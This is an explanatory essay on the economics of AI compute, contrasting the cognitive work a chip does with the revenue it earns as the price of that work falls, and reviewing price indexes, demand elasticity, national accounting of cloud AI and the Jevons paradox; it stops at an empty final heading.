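# Real output and market revenue per unit of AI compute when cognitive work gets cheaper

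## What a unit of AI compute produces and what it earns

Economists who model the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) have to quantify how productive its hardware is. They can measure the work a chip does or the revenue from that work, and the two measures diverge when AI lowers the price of cognitive work. For example, if a chip does the work of ten people and a year of one person's work sells for $50,000, the chip brings in $500,000 a year. If the price falls by 90 percent the next year, to $5,000, the chip does the same amount of work but brings in $50,000.

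Nothing about the chip has changed. It finishes as many tasks as before, to the same standard. What has changed is the amount that a buyer will hand over for one more task. (The dollar figures for this chip are illustrative, here and below. The rate of decline is realistic: *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, cites earlier estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls five- to tenfold a year, or by 80 to 90 percent, and some estimates are far higher.)

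### Revenue per unit of compute

AI developers call their main input compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes it as specialized chips and the data centers and electricity that run them. For an economic model, it is enough to treat compute as a capacity to perform calculations, measured in a fixed unit such as one standard chip running for a year.

Let *a* stand for the amount of cognitive work that one unit of compute does in a given time, and *p* for the price of one unit of that work. Revenue per unit of compute, *r*, is then

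r = pa

In the example, *a* is 10 person-years of work per year, so *r* is 10 × $50,000 = $500,000 in the first year and 10 × $5,000 = $50,000 in the second. The equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself, but using it requires a modeler to specify which of the two factors changed.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q | compute, in fixed units |
| a | cognitive work that one unit of compute does (its physical productivity) |
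| X = aQ | total cognitive work that AI does |
| p | price of one unit of cognitive work, relative to the general price level |
| r = pa | revenue per unit of compute |
| q | purchase price of a new unit of compute |
| s | share of revenue that firms reinvest in compute |
| δ | yearly rate at which compute wears out or becomes obsolete |
| η | price elasticity of demand |
| σ | elasticity of substitution |

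The example holds *a* fixed to show the effect of changing *p* alone. In practice *a* changes too, because better software lets the same chip do more work or harder work. This can outweigh a falling price, so *r* need not fall. In a 2026 podcast interview with two economists, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though the world by then had much more compute and better chips. He attributed this to smarter models, which he said raise the value of an hour on any chip.

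### Tokens, and two meanings of "real"

AI companies mostly sell their work by the token, a short piece of text (often a word or part of one) that a language model reads or writes. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) treats such a company like any other firm, turning training data and compute into tokens as a pizzeria turns ingredients, rent and labor into pizza. But tokens are a poor unit of cognitive work, because one model may use five hundred to answer a question that another answers in fifty. The price *p* is therefore the price of a finished task of fixed kind and quality. Cheaper tokens lower *p* only if the number of tokens per task doesn't rise enough to offset the savings.

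Nominal figures use the prices of the time. Real figures remove the effect of price changes, which is why the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) recommends them for showing how output or spending has changed over time. The word "real" can mislead in this field because an analyst can remove two different kinds of price change.

AI spending divided by the price of AI work gives a quantity of AI work, close to *X*. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) make a similar calculation in *Measuring the AI economy* and find that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,500 percent in 2024 and again in 2025. The same spending divided by the general price level gives the amount of other goods that buyers gave up for AI, which grew far more slowly. A Conversable Economist blog post on Korinek and McKelvey's work, *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), puts the spending at roughly $250 billion a year and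 quotes their explanation that the price of a given AI capability falls almost as fast as the adjusted quantity rises. The post also cautions that a 2,000 percent rise in adjusted quantity does not mean that the value of AI to its users rose by 2,000 percent. From here on, real output means the economy's final goods and services, adjusted for changes in the general price level.

### Why competition ties a chip's rent to what the last chip adds

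The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. The average product is total output divided by the number of units. In an example from OpenStax's textbook chapter *The Theory of Labor Markets*, a firm's first worker adds 4 units of output an hour, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. The four workers make 10 units an hour, so the average product is 2.5, but the marginal product of the fourth worker is 1.

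An employer decides how much to pay based on the revenue one more worker would add. In another of the chapter's examples, a worker makes two widgets an hour that sell for $4 each, so a profit-seeking firm will pay that worker up to $8 an hour. The firm keeps hiring as long as one more worker brings in more than the wage. When every firm does this, the wage ends up equal to the price of the product times the marginal product of labor. Every worker hired before the last one still brings in more than the wage.

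A Macmillan textbook applies the same rule to the rental rate of capital, which includes chips. Suppose one more chip would bring an AI company $50,000 a year and rents for $30,000, ignoring the company's other costs. Every AI company would want another chip, and their bids would push the rent up. If the rent were $60,000, they would give up chips and the rent would fall. The rent settles at *r*, the revenue from one more chip.

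There is one difference from the textbook firm. There the price stays at $4 and each new worker makes less. In the chip example each new chip does as much work as the last, and the price of the work falls. An AI company can therefore report that its marginal product, counted in tasks, is constant. For the economy as a whole tasks are only an ingredient, and the product is final goods and services. Write *Y* for real output and *F* for the way in which the economy turns cognitive work and everything else into it:

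Y = F(X, everything else), with X = aQ

One more unit of compute does *a* more units of work, and each of those adds ∂F/∂X to real output. The marginal product of compute is therefore a × ∂F/∂X. Buyers who compete with one another pay for a unit of work what it adds to their output, so p = ∂F/∂X. Put the two together and

dY/dQ = ap = r

In a competitive market, revenue per unit of compute equals the real output that the last unit adds. When the chip's earnings fall from $500,000 to $50,000 while *a* stays constant, its marginal contribution to the economy also falls by 90 percent.

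*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) builds a growth model on this structure. Work in the model is the sum of human labor and compute/α, where α is the compute needed for one unit of work (1/a in the symbols above). In competitive markets, each input earns its marginal product. While compute limits automation, its marginal value falls steadily, even though the compute needed for each automated task stays the same. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, gave a more pessimistic version of the same idea in the interview with Patel. He read Moore's law, which usually describes how fast computing gets cheaper, as the value of computation halving every 18 months because the world runs out of good uses for it that quickly.

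The result dY/dQ = r depends on competition. A seller with market power has to cut its price to sell more, so it values another worker's output at the marginal revenue, which OpenStax notes is below the price. The equality also fails where AI work has benefits that nobody pays for. Competition is still a reasonable starting assumption. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that the cognitive work today's AI can do will become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers. By its arithmetic, an AI job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years if costs fell fourfold each year. Work that only the newest models can do may keep a premium for longer.

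### Four quantities that look alike

Suppose that the price of work fell in the example because three more chips came into use. The first chip's work went where it was worth most and added $500,000 a year of final goods and services. The second chip adds $300,000, the third $150,000 and the fourth $50,000, since the best uses are already taken. All four do the same kind of work, so no buyer has to pay more for one chip's work than for another's, and every chip earns what the fourth is worth. (With chips this lumpy the price could settle a little lower, somewhere above the worth of a fifth chip. With millions of chips that gap closes.)

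| | One chip | Four chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done, in person-years of work | 10 | 40 |
| Real output added in total | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Real output added by the last chip | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Revenue received by all chips | $500,000 | $200,000 |

With one chip, every measure equals $500,000, which is ten person-years at $50,000 each. With four chips, the number of tasks quadruples, total real output from AI doubles to $1 million, and revenue falls 60 percent to $200,000. The marginal chip adds $50,000, a tenth of what the first one did, while the average chip adds $250,000, five times as much as the marginal chip. The $800,000 of real output that the chips' sellers do not receive goes to their customers and to the owners of other inputs. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), AI firms' revenue is likely to be only a small share of the value they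 create, so a gap of this kind probably exists in practice.

Whether revenue rises or falls as the price drops depends on the price elasticity of demand, η. OpenStax's *Price Elasticity of Demand and Price Elasticity of Supply* defines it as the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. Economists often drop the minus sign. When the price falls, buyers spend more in total if η is above one and less if it is below one. In the table, the quantity quadruples while the price falls to a tenth, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. In the interview, Patel gave the examples of coal in nineteenth-century Britain, on which total spending rose as it got cheaper, and food, where people eat enough and stop. It is not yet known which of the two cognitive work will resemble. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind who also took part, said that economists simply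 do not have the data on consumers' demand elasticities.

The gap between tasks completed and real output can become extreme. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of substitution, σ, below one). In that model, total production stays finite even with an infinite amount of any one task, because the scarce tasks limit it. Computers are a precedent. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Slides for his talk of the same name show that computing's share of US income has stayed at a few percent since the 1980s, which Jones attributes to rapid price declines.

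### Two questions for a growth model

Anyone who models rapid AI growth has to decide which of these quantities governs the growth of real output and which governs how much new compute firms buy. The task count overstates growth. A chip does ten people's work whatever the price, but in a competitive market a lower price for that work means that one more unit of it adds less real output. Revenue alone misstates how much compute firms buy, because they pay other costs out of it first, can add investors' money to it, and buy chips whose price *q* also changes.

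The choice matters so much because, in these models, an error in valuing compute carries over into the next round of investment. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. A modeler who values the 40 person-years in the table at the old price of $50,000 credits the four chips with $2 million a year. Their real contribution is $1 million, and their revenue is $200,000. If the model then reinvests half of the credited sum in new chips, it spends $1 million, whereas half of actual revenue would be $100,000.

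Low revenue could slow the loop, but for a while, at least, firms can buy more compute than their revenue would pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut back sharply if their investments fail to generate revenue, and that the fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow substantially. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that AI labs' budgets rest largely on investors' expectations rather than on current revenue, and that even very profitable companies are reaching the limit of what their own cash can cover. A June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year.

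## Measuring the work AI does and the price of that work

To calculate growth or reinvestment, a modeler needs numbers for *a*, the work that a unit of compute does, and *p*, the price of that work. Both depend on what counts as one unit of work. Analysts measure work in calculations, tokens, finished tasks or hours of human work, and the price per unit can fall on one of these measures while it rises on another.

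### Choosing a unit

Calculations are the easiest to count, and they suit *Q* because a calculation is the same amount of arithmetic on any chip. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 for about 5.5 times the price in 2025 dollars, so one GB300 counts as about 200 P100s in *Q*. A modeler who counts chips instead has to put that improvement into *a*. Either choice works if the improvement is counted only once. But calculations are a poor measure of *X*, because better software can finish the same task with fewer of them, and the amount of work would then seem to fall even though it hadn't.

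Tokens hold the amount of text constant. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, treat them as a measure of work done, on the grounds that token prices reflect the computing and energy behind the text. But models differ widely in how many tokens they spend on the same answer, and reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps first, spend the most. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how such models do better on many tasks the more their users spend on running them. Here is an illustrative case:

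| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $4 |
| Tokens per attempt | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per attempt | 2 cents | 4 cents |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per finished task | 4 cents | 5 cents |

The newer model's price per token is 60 percent lower, but each attempt at the task costs twice as much because it uses five times as many tokens. The cost of a finished task, including failed attempts, rises only from 4 cents to 5 because the newer model succeeds on 80 percent of attempts, compared with 50 percent for the older one. The newer model can still be cheaper overall if somebody has to check every attempt. At $1 per check, a finished task costs $2.04 with the older model and $1.30 with the newer one.

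*p* and *X* are based on finished tasks, which hold the result constant, but tasks of fixed kind and quality are hard to find. Benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) supply fixed tasks, but these are mostly exam questions with an answer key. Any fixed list of tasks also becomes outdated, and work that AI could not do last year has no AI price from that year for comparison. Some vendors now charge by the task. Bontadini and colleagues cite Salesforce's Agentforce, which costs a fixed amount per completed conversation, and suggest adjusting such prices for the share of tasks that an AI agent completes without human help.

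Human-equivalent hours make it possible to add up different kinds of tasks by counting each as the time a person would need for it. The person-years in the chip example are a unit of this type. Tasks with equal hours represent equal human effort, but they may differ in value. The unit also suggests that AI labor is as flexible as human labor, although a system that does a thousand hours of translation may be unable to do one hour of management. Counts of AI "workers" are even less precise, because they depend on which model the same hardware runs. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models (the most capable ones), or billions on efficient open models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound with cheap models at nearly 2 billion, more than ten times the highest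 figure for frontier models.

### More compute, or more work from the same compute

Since X = aQ, total work can grow because there is more compute or because each unit of compute does more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in one year, while compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. This means *a* rose by a factor of about 1.8 (4.6/2.6). Better software probably explains part of this rise, and features of newer chips that a count of calculations misses may also contribute. A model with a constant *a* would have predicted only 2.6 times as much agent work.

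Holding *a* constant is fair when the AI model and the tasks stay the same. Twice as many copies of one model do twice as much work. It stops being fair when part of the new compute goes into training a better model, and an essay by Epoch AI shows how large the effect could be. Let *T* be the compute that a developer spends on training and *I* the compute it spends on running the result. The essay assumes that output doubles when *I* doubles and *T* stays fixed. It also assumes that a developer can cut *T* by a factor *x* and still get the same output by raising *I* by a factor of *x* to the power *c*. In symbols, if *f* is output, then

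f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·xᶜ)

This holds for every *x*, so set *x* equal to *T*. Training compute drops to 1, and the right-hand side becomes f(1, I·Tᶜ). Because output is proportional to running compute when training compute is fixed, total work is

X = constant × I·Tᶜ

The essay puts *c* at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Suppose a company doubles its compute and keeps the same split between training and running models, so that both *I* and *T* double. If *c* is 1, the company gets four times the work from twice the compute, so *a* doubles. If *c* is 0.5, *a* rises by about 41 percent. *a* stays the same only if *c* is zero, meaning that more training adds nothing.

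According to the essay, the trade-off usually spans only a few factors of ten, and every piece of output requires some minimum amount of calculation. A constant *a* is a poor assumption for tasks at the edge of what AI can do, but it becomes reasonable again for tasks that models already do well, where more training may add little.

Changing the split between training and running can also change *a* by itself. Suppose a company uses 50 units of compute for training and 50 for running. If it moves 25 units from training to running, it immediately gets 50 percent more work from its current model with no new chips. Work per unit of total compute also rises by 50 percent, but work per unit of running compute doesn't change. A modeler who wants *a* to stay constant when the split changes should count only running compute in *Q* and treat training as a separate expense that raises *a* later. Training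 also accumulates in the essay's toy economy, where *T* keeps growing as long as some chips are training, so *a* would rise even if the stock of chips stayed the same.

Any figure for *a* from this literature has two limitations. The essay sets price effects aside, so its increasing returns are returns in work, and we can infer little from them about revenue or real output. A figure based on the best models also doesn't apply to all the world's chips, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025.

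### A price index built from 21 model releases

The price *p* is harder to measure. Bontadini and colleagues made an early attempt in a preliminary draft dated April 2026. They took the launch prices of 21 models released by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI between March 2023 and March 2026, and averaged each model's price for a million input tokens and a million output tokens. They turned these averages into an index, with GPT-4's $45 set to 100, and fitted a trend line to the logarithm of the index.

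The trend gives full weight to thirteen models that the draft classes as mainstream frontier models. Six models that launched at a premium get a quarter of that weight, because the draft attributes their high prices to a temporary lead over competitors. The trend excludes DeepSeek R1, at $1.37 per million tokens, as a one-time competitive shock, and GPT-5.2 Pro, at $94.50, as a specialist product.

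On this basis the price of a token fell by 24.5 percent a year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 46 percent to a rise of 6 percent, so the data are consistent with no fall. A second index divides each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. This adjusted price fell by 38.5 percent a year, with an interval from 14 to 56 percent. In the draft's interpretation, posted token prices understate the annual fall in the cost of AI by the difference, 14 percentage points.

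The regression has 19 models, so choices about individual models can affect the result, and some of those choices are hard to defend. The draft counts GPT-5.4 Pro as mainstream and gives it full weight, but excludes GPT-5.2 Pro for belonging to the "pro" tier. DeepSeek R1 is the kind of cheap entrant that lowers the price of a given capability. The draft's appendix also places OpenAI's o3 in October 2025, whereas Epoch AI lists its release as April 16, 2025.

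No later version seems to have appeared. *Our AI work* (Haskel 2026), a running list of the group's research, includes only the spring conference version. It gives the result as quality-adjusted falls of 30 percent, which matches neither of the draft's two rates.

### Does dividing by a capability score make sense?

Dividing a price by a score on the capabilities index doesn't make sense the way dividing it by a weight does, because the index has no zero that means a complete absence of capability. Two reference points set its scale, about 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, much as the freezing and boiling points of water set the Celsius scale. A model that scores 150 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 75, just as a day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as a day at 10.

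How much this matters is easy to check. The draft's appendix implies a score of about 86 for GPT-4 if GPT-5 has 150. Adding or subtracting the same number of points from every model's score leaves the ranking and all the gaps between models as they were. It should make no difference to the price index, but it does:

| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Adjusted price of GPT-5 (GPT-4 = 100) | Trend fall per year |
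|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the draft | 86 | 150 | 7.6 | 38.5% |
| 50 points subtracted | 36 | 100 | 4.8 | about 48% |
| 100 points added | 186 | 250 | 9.9 | about 32% |

Refitting the trend to the appendix's figures reproduces the draft's 38.5 percent and gives the other two rates. So the size of the quality adjustment depends on where the scale happens to start. Its direction is more reliable, because a positive score that rises over time always makes the adjusted price fall faster than the unadjusted one.

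The end value doesn't follow from the formula either. According to the draft, the token price fell from $45 to $21 and the adjusted price fell from $45 to about $8. The $21 is the price of GPT-5.4 Pro, but that model's adjusted index in the appendix is 25.1, which implies an adjusted price of about $11. The $8 figure fits Claude Opus 4.6, which has an index of 18.6 and a token price of $15. Some of the implied capability scores are also off. The appendix's figures imply a score of about 116 for the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the text lists 130. They imply about 131 for o1, while Epoch AI publishes 142.67.

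A hedonic regression, which statisticians have long used for computers, avoids the problem of the zero. It estimates how much more buyers pay for a more capable model and how prices change from month to month at equal capability. *The Price of Intelligence* uses this form:

log price = α + β × capability + month effect

Adding 100 points to every capability score changes only the constant α, and stretching the scale shrinks β to match. In both cases, the month effects, which make up the price index, stay the same. Bontadini and colleagues decided against this method because they think it works badly when progress comes in jumps. That concern is reasonable, but dividing by the score doesn't resolve it.

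The regression estimates that the price per token at equal capability fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an interval from 10 to 59 percent. An index that follows each model's own price over time shows a fall of only 7 percent. It misses almost all the improvement, which comes from new models that launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass. This matters for official figures because the US consumer price index also compares each software product only with itself.

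The regression still depends on the distances between scores. When *The Price of Intelligence* left out six benchmarks that models may have seen in training, the ranking of the models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998). But the estimated price decline shrank from 40 to 29 percent a year with the paper's preferred treatment of measurement error, and from 59 to 32 percent when treating the scores as exact.

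### The price of a fixed level of performance

Another approach is to pick a test score and track the lowest cost of reaching it. This avoids the need for a capability scale and accounts for the number of tokens used. Epoch AI's newest estimate uses this approach. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

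| Source | What the estimate follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bontadini and colleagues | Launch price per token of frontier models | 24.5% |
| Bontadini and colleagues | The same, divided by a capability score | 38.5% |
| *The Price of Intelligence* | Posted price per token at equal capability | about 40% |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of reaching a given test score | about 92% |

These numbers are compatible because they measure different things. The first tracks what developers charge for their best models. The last tracks how quickly the price of an already achieved level of performance falls, counting only the cheapest model that reaches that level. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), the source of the five- to tenfold yearly fall mentioned earlier, also holds performance fixed. It adds that much of the progress on benchmarks came from using more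 costly models, so a buyer who always wants the best model can spend more each year even as any given level of performance gets cheaper.

For a model with tasks of fixed quality, the fixed-performance figures come closest to *p*, but the model shouldn't use a single constant rate of decline. Roodman and Bye find that the cost falls by 66 percent a quarter (75-fold a year) when AI models first reach a level of performance, and by 32 percent a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. The rate also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. These figures measure the cost of answering test questions. Office work may also need retries and a person to check the result, and those costs need not fall at the same speed.

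An estimate per finished task for the whole market would be even more useful. *The Price of Intelligence* tried to make one, but the data were not good enough. Two of its three series rise and one falls, and every interval includes zero. The main reason is that the token counts per task come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which the paper had to apply to all earlier months. This doesn't count against Epoch AI's result, because the paper's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models used for that result.

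Much of the measured fall in *p* reflects a rise in *a*, so a modeler should take both numbers from the same kind of task, over the same period. When competition keeps prices close to costs and the rent of a chip holds steady, a 13-fold fall in the cost of a task means that a chip can do about 13 times as many of them. If *a* stayed constant while *p* fell 13-fold, r = pa would also fall 13-fold, and a chip would lose 92 percent of its revenue in a year. Actual chip rents haven't fallen like that; as Patel noted, an H100 recently cost more to rent than it had three years earlier. The factor of 1.8 for agent capacity is much lower than 13, probably because it doesn't count the gain when a smaller model learns to do a larger one's work.

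### How national accounts record AI bought through the cloud

Checking a forecast against official statistics is also difficult because national accounts record investment under the firms that own the assets, and most firms use AI on machines they don't own.

Suppose a law firm sells $10 million of services a year, pays $9 million in wages and profits, and uses $1 million worth of AI. If it owned the chips and software, the accounts would show $10 million of value added, including $1 million of income from AI capital. If it buys the same AI from a cloud company, the accounts treat the $1 million as intermediate consumption, meaning an input that the firm uses up in production, like paper. The law firm's value added is then $9 million, and it appears to use no AI capital. The other $1 million is counted as the cloud company's value added (leaving aside what the cloud company buys from others).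 Total value added is $10 million in both cases, but in the second the statistics place the AI in the technology sector, even though it is doing legal work.

Bontadini and colleagues argue that such payments are effectively rent for capital that the user doesn't own, which they call shadow capital. Counting it would move capital income from the companies that supply AI to the industries that use it. The national total would stay roughly the same unless the suppliers earn unusually high profits, in which case capital's share of national income may look too large. The draft estimates that businesses and developers spent about $20 billion worldwide in 2025 on direct access to AI models, nearly all of it as an intermediate input.

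The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, closes part of the gap. It treats a long-term contract for dedicated cloud hardware as the user's investment if the user bears the operating risk, and it counts software licenses of a year or more as the user's assets. Most firms buy AI through pay-per-use access, which these rules don't cover. According to the draft, it is also wrong not to count spending on cloud services as investment when a firm uses them to build something lasting, such as its own customized model.

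When Bontadini and colleagues added cloud payments back for US industries outside software, the share of income going to digital capital in those industries rose appreciably. The adjustment includes ordinary cloud services as well as AI, so it is a better guide to the direction of AI's effect than to its size. Separately, Epoch AI estimates that official figures have understated US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States.

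The cloud problem can also distort estimates of a growth model's parameters. An economist who uses official data to estimate the elasticity of substitution σ between AI capital and labor will see AI get cheaper but won't see the industries that use it acquire much more. According to the draft, this biases the estimate of σ downward, making AI look like a poorer substitute for labor than it is.

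## Calculating how revenue per unit of compute falls as compute grows

Price indexes describe what has already happened to *p*. To predict it, a modeler needs a demand curve, which gives the amount of work that buyers take at each price. A common choice has two parameters:

X = D·p^(−η)

*D* is the size of the market, the amount of work buyers would purchase at a price of 1. The elasticity η is the same at every price. Real demand is less regular, and η could well fall as buyers meet more of their needs, but a constant η makes each factor's effect easier to see.

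### From the price to revenue per chip

Sellers who have *X* units of work to sell must accept the price at which buyers will take all of it. Solving the demand curve for that price gives

p = (D/X)^(1/η)

Total revenue is the price times the quantity:

pX = D^(1/η) · X^(1−1/η)

Replace *X* with *aQ* and divide by *Q* to get revenue per unit of compute:

r = D^(1/η) · a^(1−1/η) · Q^(−1/η)

With *D* fixed, total revenue rises with the amount of work whenever η is above one. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), which models chips that can either mine cryptocurrency or run AI models, uses the same rule and predicts that demand for AI will be elastic in this sense, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. But adding chips lowers revenue per chip at any finite η, because the exponent on *Q* in the last equation is −1/η, which is negative.

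Here is what happens when compute grows tenfold while *a* and *D* stay the same (all values are multiples of the starting value):

| η | Price of work | Total revenue | Revenue per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 6.3 | 0.63 |

A chip that used to earn $500,000 a year now earns about $158,000 if η is 2, and $5,000 if η is 0.5.

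The equations also show why firms keep buying chips as revenue per unit of compute falls. One more chip earns *r* for its owner but adds only (1−1/η)·r to industry revenue, because it slightly lowers the price of every other chip's work. If η is 2, half of the new chip's earnings come at the expense of chips already running. If η is below one, the purchase reduces industry revenue. A company that owns little of the world's compute buys the chip anyway, since nearly all of the loss falls on its competitors.

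### More chips and better software have different effects

Suppose η is 2 and better software triples *a* while *Q* stays fixed. Total work triples and the price falls to 0.58 of its old level. Each chip does three times as much work at that price, so its revenue rises to 1.73 times its old level. If the number of chips triples instead, total work, the price and total revenue are the same as in the software case, but the revenue is spread over three times as many chips, so revenue per chip falls to 0.58 of its old level.

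Better software raises a chip's revenue only if η is above one. If η is 0.5, tripling *a* cuts the price to a ninth and the chip's revenue to a third.

This matters for models that combine hardware and software into a single quantity called effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times in compute per dollar, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency, and rounds the result of about 11 down to 10. The combined figure is enough to predict *X*, which depends only on the product *aQ*, but *r* also depends on how the growth is split between software and compute. With η at 2 and *D* fixed, an 11.25-fold rise in effective compute would multiply revenue per chip by 3.4 if it all came from software and by 0.3 if it all came from more compute. With the actual mix (3 times from algorithms, 3.75 times from compute), *r* falls by about 11 percent a year.

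### The Jevons paradox

People who expect cheaper AI to bring in more money often cite the Jevons paradox, which was originally about tons of coal. In 1865, many people in Britain hoped that more efficient engines and furnaces would make the country's coal last longer. William Stanley Jevons called this "a confusion of ideas" in *The Coal Question*, published that year. By his figures, the work a steam engine did with a given amount of coal had risen at least tenfold in under a century, and he argued that this greater efficiency had caused coal use to grow.

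Jevons's example is the blast furnace. The coal an industry burns equals the number of furnaces times the coal each one uses. When furnaces need less coal per ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital. Iron gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and eventually there are enough new furnaces that total coal use rises.

The same reasoning for AI shows when the paradox holds. Suppose that anyone can rent as many chips as they like at a fixed rent *c*, and that compute is the only cost. Competition then sets the price of work at c/a. Putting that price into the demand curve and dividing the work by *a* gives the number of chips in use:

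Q = D · c^(−η) · a^(η−1)

If *a* triples and η is 2, buyers buy nine times as much work and chip use triples. If η is 0.5, they buy 73 percent more work and chip use falls by 42 percent. The paradox therefore requires η to be above one. If the price of a finished task also includes other costs, such as a person to check it, the price falls by less, so η has to be even higher for chip use to rise.

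The rent *c* is fixed in this calculation, so better software brings more chips into use without changing the revenue per chip. In the earlier case, where *Q* couldn't grow, the same improvement raised revenue per chip by a factor of 1.73. How much a real improvement increases the number of chips, and how much it increases revenue per chip, depends on how easily manufacturers can expand supply.

Rising use alone is even weaker evidence about revenue, because a lower price increases the amount of work sold whenever η is above zero. In the table above, with an elasticity of 0.5, the amount of work sold grows tenfold while total revenue falls to a tenth.

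Popular accounts tend to conflate these quantities. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calling the rise in AI spending "Jevons paradox in action". In the figures given, the price of a token has fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023, and spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. These figures cover different periods, so we cannot calculate an elasticity from them.

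The article also reports figures from the consulting firm Bain that do cover a single period. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the cost of a token halved and the number of tokens used grew by 450 percent, which implies that total spending rose by a factor of 2.75 (5.5 × 0.5). Revenue per unit of compute rose only if the compute serving these customers grew by less than that. η can't be estimated from Bain's figures either, because its analysts attribute part of the growth to companies upgrading to better models and to agents that use more tokens per query, and both could have raised token use without any fall in price.

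### Wages cap the price at first

The demand curve so far has treated AI as the only seller of cognitive work, but people sell it too. In Restrepo's model, people and compute are interchangeable within a task. No buyer will then pay more for AI's work than a person would charge for the same result, so the wage is a ceiling on *p*. (Work that no person could do, for instance because it has to be finished in seconds, has no such ceiling.)

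While AI does only a little of the work, its price also stays close to the ceiling. Let *L* be the amount of work that people do. The price now depends on the total:

p = (D/(L + aQ))^(1/η)

Suppose that people do 100 units of work throughout, AI starts with 1 unit, and η is 2. The last two columns are multiples of the starting value:

| AI work | All work | Price, and revenue per unit of compute | Total AI revenue |
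|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 110 | 0.96 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.71 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.30 | 303 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |

The first tenfold increase in compute reduces revenue per chip by 4 percent. The last reduces it by 67 percent, almost as much as in the formula without people. At the start, raising AI's work by 1 percent raises all work by only 0.01 percent, so AI sellers face an elasticity of about 200 even though η is 2. A modeler who estimates η from those early years and projects it forward will predict nearly stable revenue per chip long after it has begun to fall steeply.

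In the table, human workers' pay falls along with the price, since they sell the same thing. In practice, some would leave for other work, which would reduce *L* and slow the fall a little.

### Competition then pulls the price towards cost

A human worker's wage limits what an AI company can charge for the same work. A company with the only capable AI could charge just under the wage. Once two companies offer work that buyers consider interchangeable, they can undercut each other to win customers until the price reaches the cost of doing the work. If a person earns $50,000 a year and a chip that does ten people's work rents for $100,000 a year, the compute for a person-year of work costs $10,000. Ignoring other costs, competition can push the price 80 percent below the wage.

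The chip's rent isn't fixed, because AI companies bid it up as long as a chip earns more than it rents for. If chips are scarce enough, the rent could reach $500,000, which would bring the cost of a person-year back to $50,000. In that case, competition between AI companies would only move the profit from them to the chip owners. For the price of the work to fall, somebody has to supply more chips or get more work out of each one. As chip supply expands, *r* moves towards the yearly cost of owning a new chip.

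*From AGI to ASI* gives some evidence that competition is already lowering prices. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen faster than the fourfold yearly drop the paper conservatively estimates for compute costs. The paper attributes the falling prices partly to price competition, along with better hardware, algorithms and ways of running the models.

Eventually the ceiling works in reverse. In Restrepo's long run, where AI can do every task, nobody pays a worker more than the value of the compute that would replace them, which is r/a in the symbols used here. If a chip earns $50,000 and does ten people's work, each of those people can earn at most $5,000. (Whether *r* itself keeps falling in such an economy is a separate question.)

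### How fast demand would have to grow

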